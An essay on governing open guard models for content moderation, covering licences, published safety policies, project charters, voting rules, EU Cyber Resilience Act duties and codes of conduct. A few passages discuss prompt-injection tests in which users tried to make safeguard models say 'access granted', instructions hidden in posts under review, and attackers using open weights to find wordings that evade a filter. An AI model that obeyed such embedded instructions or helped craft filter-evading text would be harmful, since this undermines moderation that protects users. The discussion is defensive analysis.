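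In one of the report's chat tests, OpenAI told the models in the system message not to say "access granted" unless a secret condition was met, then tried to get them to say it through user messages. The larger safeguard model resisted 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%, each less often than the general model it came from. The result also matters for moderation, because a post under review arrives in the user message and its writer can put instructions in it. OpenAI didn't run this test on classification, so the numbers aren't failure rates for moderation, but I expect they would worry anyone planning to let the smaller model decide alone.

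### The policies OpenAI has published since

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard without its own full policies, as Hugging Face complained at the time. In March 2026 it published a set of policies for protecting teenagers. According to OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), they cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous activities and challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods. Common Sense Media and everyone.ai, both outside organisations, advised on what to include and on borderline cases.

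The release gave outsiders a working text to criticise line by line, translate or extend. OpenAI published it through the ROOST Model Community, a group that shares experience with open safety models, and invited people to contribute further policies there. everyone.ai has since written one about chatbots that encourage teenagers to rely on them too much or to shut out other people. This is roughly what advocates of shared norms had asked for, on a small scale.

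OpenAI also says the teen policies don't reflect the full extent of its internal policies. The published ones may still become influential, because a developer in a hurry will probably copy all six unchanged. Common Sense Media's Robbie Torney hopes they will set a "safety floor" across the industry. If they do, the people who accept changes to the shared text will have a say over many services whose developers have never heard of them.

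### Three kinds of licence

Permissive licences let people do nearly anything with a work as long as they keep the legal notices. Apache 2.0, which OpenAI chose for gpt-oss-safeguard, is among the most common. Other companies write their own terms and attach an acceptable-use policy that lists what users must not do. Meta does this for Llama Guard 4, and Google does it for ShieldGemma 2, its guard model for images. A third kind, Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), also forbids certain uses, but in a standard text that any project can adopt. Two research collaborations wrote the best-known versions: BigScience (2022), which built the language model BLOOM, and BigCode, which built the code-writing model StarCoder.

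| | Apache 2.0 | Meta's and Google's terms | OpenRAIL-M (BigScience, BigCode) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the weights? | Yes | Yes, after accepting the terms | Yes |
| Retrain? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sell? | Yes | Yes, with the terms attached; the largest companies need Meta's permission | Yes, with the restrictions attached |
| Use for censorship? | Nothing forbids it | Not named, though some methods are forbidden | Not named, though some purposes are forbidden |
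| Can the releaser revoke? | Not the copyright licence | Yes, after a breach | BigScience calls its grant irrevocable; BigCode makes it conditional on obeying the restrictions |
| Who can sue a user? | The copyright holders | Meta or Google, in California | The licensor |

The entries on censorship need explaining because censorship is the most obvious misuse of a tool that recognises forbidden speech. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* bans, among other things, gathering sensitive information about people without a legal right to it. Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* bans tracking or monitoring people without their consent. BigScience forbids uses that harm people because of their social behaviour, online or offline. A government that filtered criticism of itself might break one of these rules, depending on how it did so. All three also require users to obey the law, but that doesn't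 prevent censorship where the law requires it.

The company terms can also limit a safety project's use of a model after it has been downloaded. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, last modified in April 2026, give Google the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise" and require a user whose licence Google has terminated to delete every copy. Google can also update the list of prohibited uses, so the rules may change after the download. Google's *ShieldGemma 2 model card* says that the model is subject to that list.

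Meta withholds rights to its multimodal Llama 4 models, which handle both images and text, from people and companies based in the European Union. Llama Guard 4 handles images and comes under the same licence, so a community based in the EU seems to have no licence to build on it, although it may use a finished product that contains the model. Companies whose services had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out need separate permission from Meta. Meta can also make exceptions to its list of prohibited uses. According to its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, researchers and government agencies can write in about such uses, and Meta will consider them case by case.

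Both companies forbid attempts to get round safety measures. As written, this covers a red-teamer who looks for messages that Llama Guard misses, though the rule is presumably aimed at people who want to do harm. Neither list makes an exception for good-faith testing, so anyone who wants outside tests should add one in writing.

The RAIL licences also have some awkward clauses. BigScience requires users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version, which undercuts the freedom to keep an old one. BigCode dropped that requirement. BigScience also forbids generating information for use in law enforcement. Its example is predicting crimes, but the wording could cover a moderation system that prepares reports of child abuse for the police. BigCode narrowed this ban to fully automated decisions. BigScience and BigCode wrote these licences with text generators in mind, so a project that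 copies their list of restrictions for a guard model should review each clause.

### Whether to restrict uses

Without licence restrictions, someone who knows that a model could do harm would have to either keep it secret or release it to everybody unconditionally. Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, proposed legally enforceable conditions as a middle option. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) similarly argues that such licences serve the public interest by prohibiting harmful applications. BigScience argues that the possibility of enforcement deters people even when nobody is actively enforcing the restrictions.

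Open-source developers have long rejected this approach. Under the Open Source Initiative's Open Source Definition, a licence may not stop anyone from using a program in a particular field, such as business or genetic research. BigCode accepts that its own licence therefore isn't open source. One reason for the rule is that a program often combines the work of hundreds of people, and if each of them banned a few uses, nobody could tell which uses of the whole program were lawful. Another is that whoever writes the list of banned uses decides for everyone downstream, and collective governance is supposed to spread that sort of power.

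The Hippocratic License, which the programmer Coraline Ada Ehmke published in 2019, is the sharpest test of that rule. It forbids uses that violate the human rights set out in the United Nations' Universal Declaration. Since the declaration protects freedom of expression, this licence could prohibit censorship, which the others probably don't. The Open Source Initiative doesn't regard it as open source. Its supporters would answer that a definition has its priorities wrong if it protects a censor's freedom to use the software. I think that's a fair moral point, but it doesn't explain how a volunteer project could enforce the licence against a foreign ministry in court.

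The case for restrictions is weakest on enforcement. A releaser would first need a legal right that a court could enforce. Copyright protects human authorship, but training produces the weights and no human writes them. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) concludes that weights probably don't qualify for copyright, though no court has settled the question. A licence could still work as a contract. But Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that US copyright law may override such contracts, because a company can't use a contract to create rights that copyright law denies it. Courts have often been unsympathetic to that argument, so a releaser might still be able to enforce the licence.

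Then the releaser has to find out about the misuse. Scanning programs can detect that a product contains a certain model, but McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) note in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* that they are much worse at showing what people do with it. The researchers support licences that restrict use, but call the tools for tracking compliance "severely lacking". They found that 12.1% of the roughly 650,000 licensed models on Hugging Face had use restrictions, while 61.5% had ordinary open-source licences.

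Licence restrictions also tend to disappear when models are built into applications. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed licence labels from models on Hugging Face to the applications that use them on GitHub. Labels for licences written specially for machine learning, including OpenRAIL and Llama's, were kept in 4.2% of cases. Of the 321 applications that used StarCoder and declared a licence, 314 had dropped the model's. Someone who picks up one of these applications will therefore usually see no sign of the restrictions, and can hardly be deterred by them. The study looked at labels and not at contracts or behaviour, and an application's label may cover only its own code, so the results don't show that the 314 developers broke the rules or that anyone misused the model.

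Even a successful lawsuit may win no more than a promise to stop, as the licensing lawyer Kyle Mitchell notes in *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023). He adds that terms can be worthwhile even if they do not always work. That seems right for large companies, whose lawyers read licences and avoid trouble, but it also means that restrictions mostly bind the people least likely to do harm.

Google replaced its own Gemma terms with Apache 2.0 when it released the Gemma 4 models in April 2026. According to Google's *Gemma 4* (2026), this spares developers "the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service". ShieldGemma 2, which Google built on Gemma 3, remains under the older terms.

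For a guard model that a community runs, Apache 2.0 looks like the better default. Licence bans on particular uses would be hard to enforce, they omit the misuse that matters most, and they give the licensor power over people who might need to leave. Restrictions make more sense for a service that the community hosts itself, because it can put them in the terms of service and enforce them by cutting off a customer's access, without going to court.

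A project that wants to limit how its model is used has to choose a licence that contains those limits. Combining a permissive licence with a separate usage policy is a mistake. In its technical report, OpenAI offers gpt-oss-safeguard under Apache 2.0 "and our gpt-oss usage policy", but its launch post mentions only Apache. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* argues that Apache 2.0 grants rights too broad to allow additional limits on use.

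Whichever licence the developers choose, its full text belongs in the repository with the weights, and adding it takes about a minute. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), Jewitt found that 95.8% of the models with permissive labels lacked the licence text that those licences require. Without that text, a cautious company can't be sure it has any rights to the model.

### What attackers can learn

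In *Open by Design*, Bertucio gives ROOST's reply to the objection that open safeguards also help people who want to evade them. The reply is that ROOST's tools detect, label and route content but don't reveal a platform's own signals or the logic of its decisions. This is convincing for Osprey, ROOST's program for running moderation rules. Its code shows how a platform might write a rule about new accounts that send too many messages, but the actual limit stays on the platform's servers.

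It fails for a published guard model, because the weights are a large part of the decision logic. Someone who downloads Llama Guard 4 has Meta's categories and judgement in one file, and a wording that gets past that copy will get past the filter of any service that uses the model unchanged. An attacker who downloads gpt-oss-safeguard still lacks the platform's policy, unless the platform has copied a public one, such as the teen policies.

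A platform can partly offset the advantage that open weights give attackers by using things nobody can download, such as an account's history, a version of the model retrained on the platform's own cases, or human reviewers. Security is harder to reconcile with accountability, because users can contest a rule only if they can read it, and a community that publishes its policy for them also gives it to attackers who already have the weights. The community could publish the policy and keep its account signals and exact thresholds private, but users would then have to trust what they could not check.

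## Choosing a host and writing the decision rules

A community that publishes its guard model's policy must also decide who may change it. It does this in a charter, a published document that names the decision-makers and explains how they gain and lose their positions. The choice of host comes first, because a charter has little force if the host rejects it and the host can usually lock everyone else out of the accounts.

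### Founder, company, nonprofit or foundation

Most open-source projects start with the founder in charge, since a new GitHub repository belongs to whoever creates it. In *Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source*, Noori, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) think this probably suits a young project. Linux is still led by its founder. A founder can settle arguments quickly, but founders can burn out, lose interest or die, and nobody can vote them out.

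A corporate host can pay to train a guard model, which costs more than most volunteer groups can raise, but it also has its own priorities. Google, for example, is closing Perspective API at the end of the year, and the developers who depend on it had no vote in the decision.

An independent nonprofit such as ROOST can hold the project's name and accounts, and it has no product of its own to protect. But it has to raise its own money, and its board may not be accountable to anyone outside the organization. The board of Ruby Central, also a nonprofit, removed maintainers when, according to its treasurer, it feared losing its funding.

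An umbrella foundation is a nonprofit that hosts many projects and gives them shared lawyers, bank accounts and ready-made rules. Examples include the Apache Software Foundation and the Linux Foundation, which PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models, joined in 2022. Rival companies may find it easier to work on a project that none of them owns. But the project must follow the foundation's rules, which may not suit a tool that mainly judges what people are allowed to say.

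Debian, a free operating system built by volunteers, separates ownership from control, and a safety project could copy this arrangement. Under its constitution (Debian, 2022), outside organisations hold its money and property but have "no authority regarding Debian's technical or nontechnical decisions". The developers decide what happens to the property, as long as they don't ask the holder to break the law. Their elected leader can also remove an organisation from the list of trusted holders.

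A clause like that would have answered the question that Ruby Central and the RubyGems maintainers fought over: whether paying for a project gives the payer control of it. An umbrella foundation willing to sign such a clause looks like the safest host for a guard model that competing services will use. If only a company can afford the training, the project could move the name, the publishing accounts and the policy text to a separate holder and let the company keep the computers.

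### Debian, Apache and Python

Debian gives final authority to its developers, who mostly maintain the system's software packages. They elect a project leader for one year and can recall the leader by a vote. They can also overturn any decision by the leader or the leader's delegates. Overturning a decision by the technical committee, which settles disputes about the software, requires twice as many votes for as against. Changing the constitution requires three times as many votes for as against.

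The constitution also lets only delegates admit or expel developers. The leader can replace a delegate but can't reverse a decision the delegate has already made. A leader who wanted to expel a critic would have to find a delegate willing to do it, and the developers could still overturn the decision.

Debian uses a formula to set the sponsorship and quorum requirements for a vote. *Q* is half the square root of the number of developers, and *K* is either *Q* or 5, whichever is smaller. A proposal needs *K* sponsors besides its author, and the quorum is 3*Q*. With 1,039 developers, *Q* is about 16.1, so five sponsors can force a vote and the quorum is 49. Ten sponsors can immediately suspend a decision until a quick vote settles whether it stays suspended. Because of the square root, the quorum only doubles when the number of developers quadruples.

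Low turnout may explain why the quorum is so low. In the April 2026 election for project leader, 347 of the 1,039 developers voted (Giraud, 2026, *Debian Project Leader election 2026 is over, Sruthi Chandran elected!*). Chandran was the only nominee listed on the election page (Debian, 2026), though voters could also choose "None of the above". Members can use an election to remove a bad leader, but holding one doesn't ensure that more than one person will run.

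Projects at the Apache Software Foundation vote differently on code and on releases. A code change needs three votes in favour, and a single vote against vetoes it. Nobody can override a veto, but the objector must give a technical reason and may later withdraw the veto. A release needs at least three votes in favour and more for than against, so a single vote against can't block it. Members of the project's management committee cast the binding votes, and voting should normally stay open for at least 72 hours. For smaller matters, a member can announce a plan and go ahead if nobody objects within a few days, which Apache calls lazy consensus.

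In a guard-model project, the veto would favour whoever chose the original settings. Suppose eight of nine maintainers want to raise the default threshold because the filter flags too many harmless messages. If the threshold counts as code, the ninth can block the change indefinitely. The veto would also favour objections that sound technical. Someone who thinks a rule will silence survivors of violence might have to restate the complaint as an error rate before it counted. A veto makes sense for a change that might open a security hole, but an ordinary majority seems fairer for thresholds and policy wording.

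The Python programming language had a single leader, Guido van Rossum, until he stepped down in July 2018. Its core team then considered several proposals and adopted the rules in *PEP 13* (2018). The core team elects a five-member steering council after each major release. Councillors with a conflict of interest must abstain, and a decision needs a strict majority of those who don't abstain.

No more than two councillors may work for the same employer. If three of the top five candidates share an employer, the lowest-placed of the three drops out and the candidate in sixth place moves up. If a councillor changes jobs during a term and this breaks the limit, at least one councillor has to resign. *PEP 8015*, a rival proposal that the core team didn't adopt, contained the same limit and counted subsidiaries as part of the company.

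Python also makes it hard to expel people. At least two-thirds of the council must agree, which means four votes when all five councillors take part. The core team can dismiss one councillor or the whole council by a two-thirds vote. Any core team member can call that vote, provided another seconds it within a week. The council can't change these rules by itself.

The table applies some of these rules to the earlier example of a guard-model project with nine maintainers, assuming that all nine vote.

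| Decision | Rule | With nine maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Change the code | Apache: three for, nobody against | One objector can block it |
| Publish a release | Apache: three for, more for than against | Five votes for, if nobody abstains |
| Suspend a leader's decision at once | Debian: 2*K* sponsors | Three sponsors |
| Overturn a leader's decision | Debian: *K* sponsors, then a majority | Two sponsors, then five votes |
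| Dismiss a councillor | Python: two-thirds of voters | Six votes |
| Change the charter | Python: two-thirds; Debian: three to one | Six votes under Python's rule, seven under Debian's |

These rules give power to the people who build the software and no vote to people who only use it. Existing members also control who joins. Python's core team, for example, admits a new member by a two-thirds vote, which the council can veto. This is reasonable for a programming language, because its users are mostly programmers and can join by contributing. It is harder to defend for a filter, because the people whose messages it blocks may never have heard of the project. If a community wants patients or teachers to help set the limits, as Hugging Face's post proposed, its charter has to reserve seats for them and specify who fills those seats.

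### Who appoints whom at ROOST

ROOST is the closest thing to a working model for safety tools. Its *Project Roles* states that ROOST, the host, has ultimate administrative control over the repositories. ROOST's board appoints a technical design committee of people with industry experience to guide the overall direction and the roadmap. ROOST also appoints each project's first maintainers, who decide what code to accept and when to publish it.

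ROOST's board has seven members. *ROOST Welcomes Inaugural Board of Directors to Guide Mission and Long-Term Governance* (François) lists Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister; Angela Lungati, who runs the open-source non-profit Ushahidi; and Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla. Another member, Vincent Courson, works at Google.

If two maintainers of ROOST's Osprey program disagree about a default setting, they first look for rough consensus, meaning broad agreement without a formal vote. If they can't reach it, the design committee can advise them or break the tie. They then record the decision in the project's issue tracker, where anyone can read it. A public file in the repository lists the maintainers, so outsiders can also see who was entitled to decide.

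Maintainers can appoint further maintainers, or their own replacements, without asking ROOST. ROOST may appoint a replacement only in cases of inactivity, a vacancy or misconduct, so it can't replace a maintainer for disagreeing with the board. It expects to use this power very rarely. Maintainers hold their positions as individuals, not on behalf of an employer, so one who changes jobs presumably keeps the role.

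These rules are better than the ones RubyGems had because they make clear who owns a ROOST project's repository and protect stubborn maintainers by limiting the grounds for removal. But *Project Roles* doesn't specify who judges misconduct, which presumably leaves it to ROOST. ROOST also sets the technical limits within which maintainers may accept changes, so it could narrow a maintainer's power without removing anyone. The rules also contain no procedure for maintainers to dismiss a member of the committee or the board.

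Other contributors have no vote, but ROOST consults community members in discussions and open meetings, and long-standing contributors are strong candidates when a maintainer position opens. According to Bertucio, ROOST lets people take part under a pseudonym and without a public email address, which matters in work that can attract threats. Pseudonyms would complicate an election, because one person could register several and vote with each.

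### Starting with few rules

ROOST has deliberately kept its rules few. Bertucio calls the approach "minimum viable governance", a phrase borrowed from the open-source advocate Sarah Novotny. A project has only the formal structure it needs at its present stage, and adds more when a clear need appears. For the design committee, ROOST recruited the first members and planned to work out with them, towards the end of their term, how to choose their successors.

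The history of larger projects partly supports this. Qiu, Yang and Zhou (2026), in *From Collaboration to Regulation*, traced the written rules of PyTorch, TensorFlow and Paddle, three toolkits for building AI models, up to the end of 2024. They collected 109 documents and found 265 substantive changes to the rules. Instructions for everyday work, such as how to submit code or report a fault, generally came first. Rules about who holds which role, and how people get it, tended to come later. The projects also kept adjusting their working procedures, which accounted for 45% of all changes, but seldom revised the rules about roles.

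A young project that copied Debian's constitution would therefore be doing something these three didn't, and would probably waste time, because five people don't need a formula for sponsors. Rules written before anyone has disagreed are mostly guesses, and a wrong guess can be awkward to remove once somebody benefits from it.

But the order in which projects write down their rules may not be the order in which they began following them. Qiu and colleagues found that the projects sometimes wrote down arrangements they were already using. PyTorch's 2019 governance document named people who already held the roles it described. Before it was published, a newcomer would have had to work out PyTorch's power structure by watching.

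Delay in writing the rules also helps whoever holds the accounts. Five days after the first removals at RubyGems, Martin Emde proposed a rule for removing owners, when everyone could see which side it would help. ROOST's first committee has a say in how the next committee's members are chosen. Its members may well design a fair method, but they have an interest in the result.

A project can keep its working procedures loose and still fix a few things on the first day, before anyone knows whom they will favour:

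- who holds each control point, and which actions need a vote first
- how the members can remove a decision-maker, including one whom the host appointed
- how many votes it takes to change the charter
- when the first appointees' terms end, and who fills the seats if nobody has agreed on a method by then

The last item matters most for an arrangement like ROOST's. A promise to design elections later is much stronger if the maintainers automatically gain the right to elect the committee when the deadline passes.

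### What governance files contain

Many projects on GitHub keep their charter in a file called GOVERNANCE.md, next to the code. Noori and colleagues compared the first and latest versions of these files in 637 projects, using data up to 2022. They used software to identify who each rule was about, what action it covered, and whether it allowed or required that action.

The files grew more detailed. The average number of role types rose from 3.46 to 3.95, and the average number of action types rose from 3.86 to 4.46. Longer documents mention more things, so the researchers also compared equal numbers of rules from each version. The increases were then smaller, at about 0.22 and 0.23. Permissions outnumbered prohibitions by about 40 to 1.

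The sample is smaller than 637 projects, because in more than half of them the first and latest versions of the file dated from the same day. Only 279 had changed the file over a longer period, and the figures for roles and actions come from 244 and 266 projects. The paper also reports that the share of rules devoted to oversight rose from 1.6% to 2.7%. This was one of two clear changes among twenty categories of role, and at the usual 95% standard about one category in twenty would show such a change by chance, so it would be unwise to rely much on this result.

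Governance files are also rare. *Governance in Practice* (Oliveira, Conte and colleagues, 2026) searched 8,000 popular repositories and found usable governance files in 54. The search covered only files with "governance" in the name, so it would have missed projects that publish their rules on a website.

The 54 files defined 133 roles, and the same title often meant different things. At marimo, a tool for writing Python programs, maintainers are the "ultimate authority" on the project's direction. In other projects, maintainers mainly review and merge other people's changes. Oliveira and colleagues call this role drift. It matters when a charter borrows a clause, because "maintainers elect the committee" could give votes to three people in one project and thirty in another. A safer clause would name the power rather than the title, for example by giving a vote to anyone who can publish new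 weights.

They also describe a "Maintainer Paradox", in which projects write charters to spread power but then make maintainers responsible for the code, planning, newcomers and disputes. Maintainers of a guard model are also responsible for its labels and policy text. Dividing the work would help, since someone who is good at training classifiers may not be good at deciding what counts as harassment.

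The governance files in both studies rarely mention money. Only 7 of the 54 files in one study covered pay or funding. In the files that Noori and colleagues analysed, less than 0.1% of the actions were ones such as paying, compensating or penalising. A project that copies a typical governance file will therefore have no rule about funding, which was at the centre of the RubyGems dispute.

The three studies measured what projects wrote down, not whether people obeyed the rules or whether projects with better charters lasted longer, so their findings don't show that particular rules work. Noori and colleagues warn that written rules and actual practice usually differ, as they did when RubyGems neglected its rule about inactive committers.

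### Ostrom's conditions and entrenched leaders

Better evidence about practice comes from outside software. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that managed fisheries, pastures and irrigation canals for generations without a private owner or a government in charge. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified eight conditions that lasting arrangements tended to share. The right-hand column lists what each might mean for a guard model.

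| Ostrom's condition | In a guard-model project |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on the resource and its users | Possible for servers and staff time, not for downloaded weights |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Different policies for a games forum and a survivors' forum |
| People affected by the rules can help change them | Seats or votes for users |
| Monitors who answer to the users | Logs that outsiders can check |
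| Penalties that start small | A warning before a removal |
| Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | A committee that can break ties |
| Governments respect the group's right to organise | Laws that leave room for volunteer projects |
| Several layers for a large system | Maintainers for each tool, with a shared committee above them |

The comparison is limited because weights, unlike fish in a fishery, aren't used up when people download them. A guard-model project can still exhaust its maintainers' time, its money and its users' trust. The villagers Ostrom studied also usually knew one another and couldn't easily leave, whereas a service can switch filters in an afternoon. The conditions about monitoring, penalties and disputes seem to carry over best, because they concern how people behave towards each other and don't depend much on the resource.

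The evidence from online communities is less hopeful. The sociologist Robert Michels claimed that democratic organisations come under the control of a few leaders as they grow. Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill tested this claim in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (2014) by studying 683 wikis, which are websites that their readers write together. Consistent with the claim, wikis became less likely to appoint new administrators as they gained contributors, and the existing administrators gained more control.

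Findings about wikis may not apply to software projects, and a small group in charge may be good at the job. Noori and colleagues mention a study of self-hosted gaming communities in which the most successful gave their administrators even more power. Strong administrators may help a community grow, or a growing community may need more policing. Either way, a charter shouldn't rely on growth alone to spread power.

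Term limits are the obvious remedy. Every January, Debian reviews the two longest-serving members of its technical committee. Either one who has served more than three and a half years must leave at the end of that year and can't return for twelve months. The rule therefore removes at most two experienced members at a time. Python relies on elections instead of term limits for its council. In a small project with few willing candidates, a strict limit might leave seats empty, so Debian's gradual version seems better to copy.

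### Seven seats and four votes

Suppose a guard-model project sets up a seven-member committee that needs four votes to make a decision. Without a limit on how many members can work for the same employer, a company whose staff win four seats can control every decision, however the other three members vote.

With a limit of two seats per employer, no company can reach four votes alone, but two companies with two seats each can do so together. In general, if a decision takes *m* votes and no employer may hold more than *c* seats, controlling the committee takes at least *m*/*c* employers, rounded up. A limit of one seat would raise the minimum to four employers, though a small field may not have seven willing experts from seven employers.

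A company can have a lot of influence with fewer than four seats. If it has two seats and its members always vote together, while the other five members vote independently and are equally likely to vote either way, the company gets its way whenever at least two of the five agree with it. That happens in 26 of the 32 possible combinations of their votes.

| Seats voting together | Share of decisions they win |
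|---|---|
| 1 | 66% |
| 2 | 81% |
| 3 | 94% |
| 4 | 100% |

Real members talk to each other and share opinions, so the percentages are only a rough guide. They still show that a limit of two leaves a large company with more influence than an independent member. The limit's effect also depends on how the charter defines an employer. A consultant who earns most of her income from one company isn't its employee, but she may be just as reluctant to vote against it, so the definition should cover major clients and subsidiaries.

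Absences can also undo the limit. If the committee decided by a majority of those voting, as Python's council does, and only three members voted, two members from the same company could decide the outcome. Requiring four votes regardless of attendance prevents this, but it also means the committee can't decide anything when four members are away.

Finally, suppose an outside board appoints all seven members. The board can meet the limit by choosing people from seven different employers. If the board has seven directors and decides by majority, four directors can choose the whole committee. They can pick seven people who already agree with them, so they don't need to give the members instructions. The limit still prevents one company from filling the committee with its staff, but it doesn't prevent the board from favoring a certain kind of expert.

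How much this matters depends mostly on how easily the board can remove committee members. If it can dismiss them at any time, the committee is in effect an advisory body. If members serve fixed terms and the board can't remove them early, they may become quite independent, as judges sometimes do. Overlapping terms also help, because if three seats come up one year and two in each of the next two years, a new board majority can't replace most of the committee in any single year.

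The maintainers could also elect some of the members. If four are elected and three appointed, appointees who vote together need only one of the other four to win, which by the table's arithmetic gives them 94% of decisions. Electing five and appointing two would be more convincing. ROOST's board, by contrast, appoints its entire design committee. That may be right for an organisation that is still getting established, but it means that users and engineers have seats on the committee without the power to choose its members.

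### What EU law will require of the host

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and connected devices sold in Europe. Companies that sell these products are manufacturers under the Act. An organisation that isn't the manufacturer but gives lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use is an open-source software steward. A nonprofit or foundation that hosts a widely used safety tool could well be a steward, but a volunteer running a project alone wouldn't be, because a steward has to be a legal entity.

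Manufacturers have had to report certain security problems since September 11, 2026. The requirements for stewards don't take effect until December 11, 2027, according to OpenSSF's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026). Hannes Snellman's *Art. 24 CRA*, which reproduces the relevant article, gives the same date. A host therefore has about a year left to prepare.

From then on, a steward must have a documented cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities. The Linux Foundation's *How OSPOs Are Preparing Organizations for the EU Cyber Resilience Act* groups the duties into security policy, reporting, cooperation and corrective action. Stewards must report only to the extent that they help develop the product, according to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity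 agency. A foundation that only holds a bank account would presumably have less to report than one whose engineers write the code.

Whoever has to report must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due no later than 14 days after a fix becomes available. For a severe security incident, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due within a month of the 72-hour notification.

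It isn't obvious how this applies to a guard model. If someone uploads altered weights to the official account without authorization, that is plainly a security incident. A wording that gets harmful messages past the filter is harder to classify, since every filter misses some messages and attackers constantly look for the gaps. The European Commission published more than 80 pages of guidance on July 27, 2026, but it isn't binding, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

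Manufacturers' reporting duties can already affect a project indirectly. A company that finds attackers exploiting a flaw in its product may trace the flaw to an open-source component and ask the maintainers for help. According to OpenSSF, the company remains responsible for reporting the flaw. But it has 24 hours to send the first warning, so it will want the maintainers to answer quickly.

A committee that needs four votes and a 72-hour voting period can't respond quickly to a vulnerability report. The charter should therefore name at least two people who may confirm a vulnerability, speak for the project and prepare an emergency release under the two-out-of-three key rule, all without a vote. The committee can review their actions afterwards. The charter should limit this power to security fixes and exclude changes to the policy text, because otherwise someone could use it to change a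 threshold without a vote.

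## Writing and enforcing a code of conduct

A charter can forbid maintainers from slipping a threshold change into an emergency release, but someone still has to deal with a maintainer who does it anyway. Most projects leave this to a code of conduct. Developers use that term for several kinds of rules, some of which apply to far fewer people than a reader might assume.

### Whom the rules can bind

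Most codes concern how people treat each other. They forbid harassment, insults and publishing private details. Projects also have rules for contributions, such as crediting sources. Some people expect a code to include pledges about how the tools will be used, for example that nobody will turn a guard model into a tool for censorship.

| Kind of rule | Whom it binds | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|
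| How participants treat each other | Anyone who uses the project's repository, chat or events | A permanent ban from them |
| How people contribute | Anyone who submits code, labels or policy text | Rejection, and loss of the right to submit |
| What people use the tool for | Members who sign the pledge, customers of a hosted service | Loss of membership or service; nothing for a stranger with a copy |

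A project can expel a participant because it controls the places where that person wants to work, but it has nothing to withhold from an outsider who has already downloaded the weights. Only a licence might restrict what that person does with them, and use restrictions in licences are hard to enforce.

Participants also confuse these rules. In 2025, the committee that enforces the code of conduct for the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, received questions about the kernel's certificate of origin, in which contributors state that they have the right to submit their code. The committee had to explain that such questions were outside its scope (Shuah Khan, 2025, *Code of Conduct Committee report for April 2025 - September 2025*).

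### Contributor Covenant

*Code of Conduct in Open Source Projects* (Tourani, Adams and Serebrenik, 2017) found that 52 of the 150 most-watched projects on GitHub had a code of conduct. The seven popular codes it examined closely all stated a purpose, described welcome and unacceptable behaviour, explained enforcement, and defined where the rules applied.

Nineteen of the 52 projects used Contributor Covenant, a template published in 2014 by Coraline Ada Ehmke, who also wrote the Hippocratic License. She handed it to a nonprofit in 2021, and version 3.0 followed in July 2025, according to the Organization for Ethical Source (2025). The working group for version 3.0 consulted more than two dozen maintainers, moderators and other adopters. The new version has less American wording and puts more emphasis on repairing harm and bringing people back safely after an incident. Adopters add their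 own reporting and enforcement procedures through an online form.

According to Contributor Covenant's website, a code without fair enforcement is "worse than having no code of conduct at all". That is probably true for the people a code is supposed to protect. Some of them look for one when deciding whether to join a project, and it misleads them about the risk if nobody acts on complaints.

The media scholar Nathan Schneider describes moderating an email list of several hundred activists, who once spent weeks arguing over one member's behaviour because they had no agreed rules. They adopted the Contributor Covenant code of conduct by a large majority, and when the problem came back they settled it in a week. This is one anecdote from a supporter, but it suggests that much of the benefit comes from agreeing on a procedure before anyone knows who will be accused next.

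### Django's three steps

Django, a toolkit for building websites, adopted version 3.0 of the Contributor Covenant in an order worth copying. In February 2026 its conduct working group published a process for changing the rules. It updated the enforcement manual and reporting guidelines in March and adopted the code itself in April, according to Django (2026) in *Django Has Adopted Contributor Covenant 3*. Members could therefore see how the group would handle a complaint before the new rules applied to them.

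Django announced that anyone may propose a change, by email if they don't use GitHub. Changes other than minor corrections stay open for comment for 30 days, and the group must resolve every comment before accepting a change. The group can on its own approve changes to supporting documents, but a change to the code of conduct also needs approval from the board of the Django Software Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts the project.

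*The Block and Tackle of Django's Code of Conduct Working Group* (Django, 2026) describes a two-line file on GitHub that lists the working group as reviewer for every document and adds the board for the code of conduct. The post presents this as a way to make GitHub require both approvals, but GitHub has traditionally accepted approval from any one of the reviewers listed for a file. A project that copies the two lines should therefore test them on a harmless change first. If GitHub does enforce both approvals, a project could use the same setup to require a non-maintainer's approval for changes to a guard model's policy text.

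**Scope.** Django's code covers its events, its online spaces, anyone officially representing it, and behaviour elsewhere that harms the community. The Linux kernel's rules are narrower and generally leave out other forums, according to the *Linux Kernel Contributor Covenant Code of Conduct Interpretation*. A guard-model project needs some reach beyond its own spaces, since people may threaten its maintainers on social media. But Django's wording could also let the project punish someone for publishing a list of the filter's mistakes on a blog. A safer rule would cover outside behaviour only when it targets a person.

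Victims and witnesses can send complaints to one email address that the whole working group reads. If the complaint is about a member, they can write to the chairs instead, or to the board if it concerns all the chairs. The group tries to acknowledge a report within a day and give a first response within a week.

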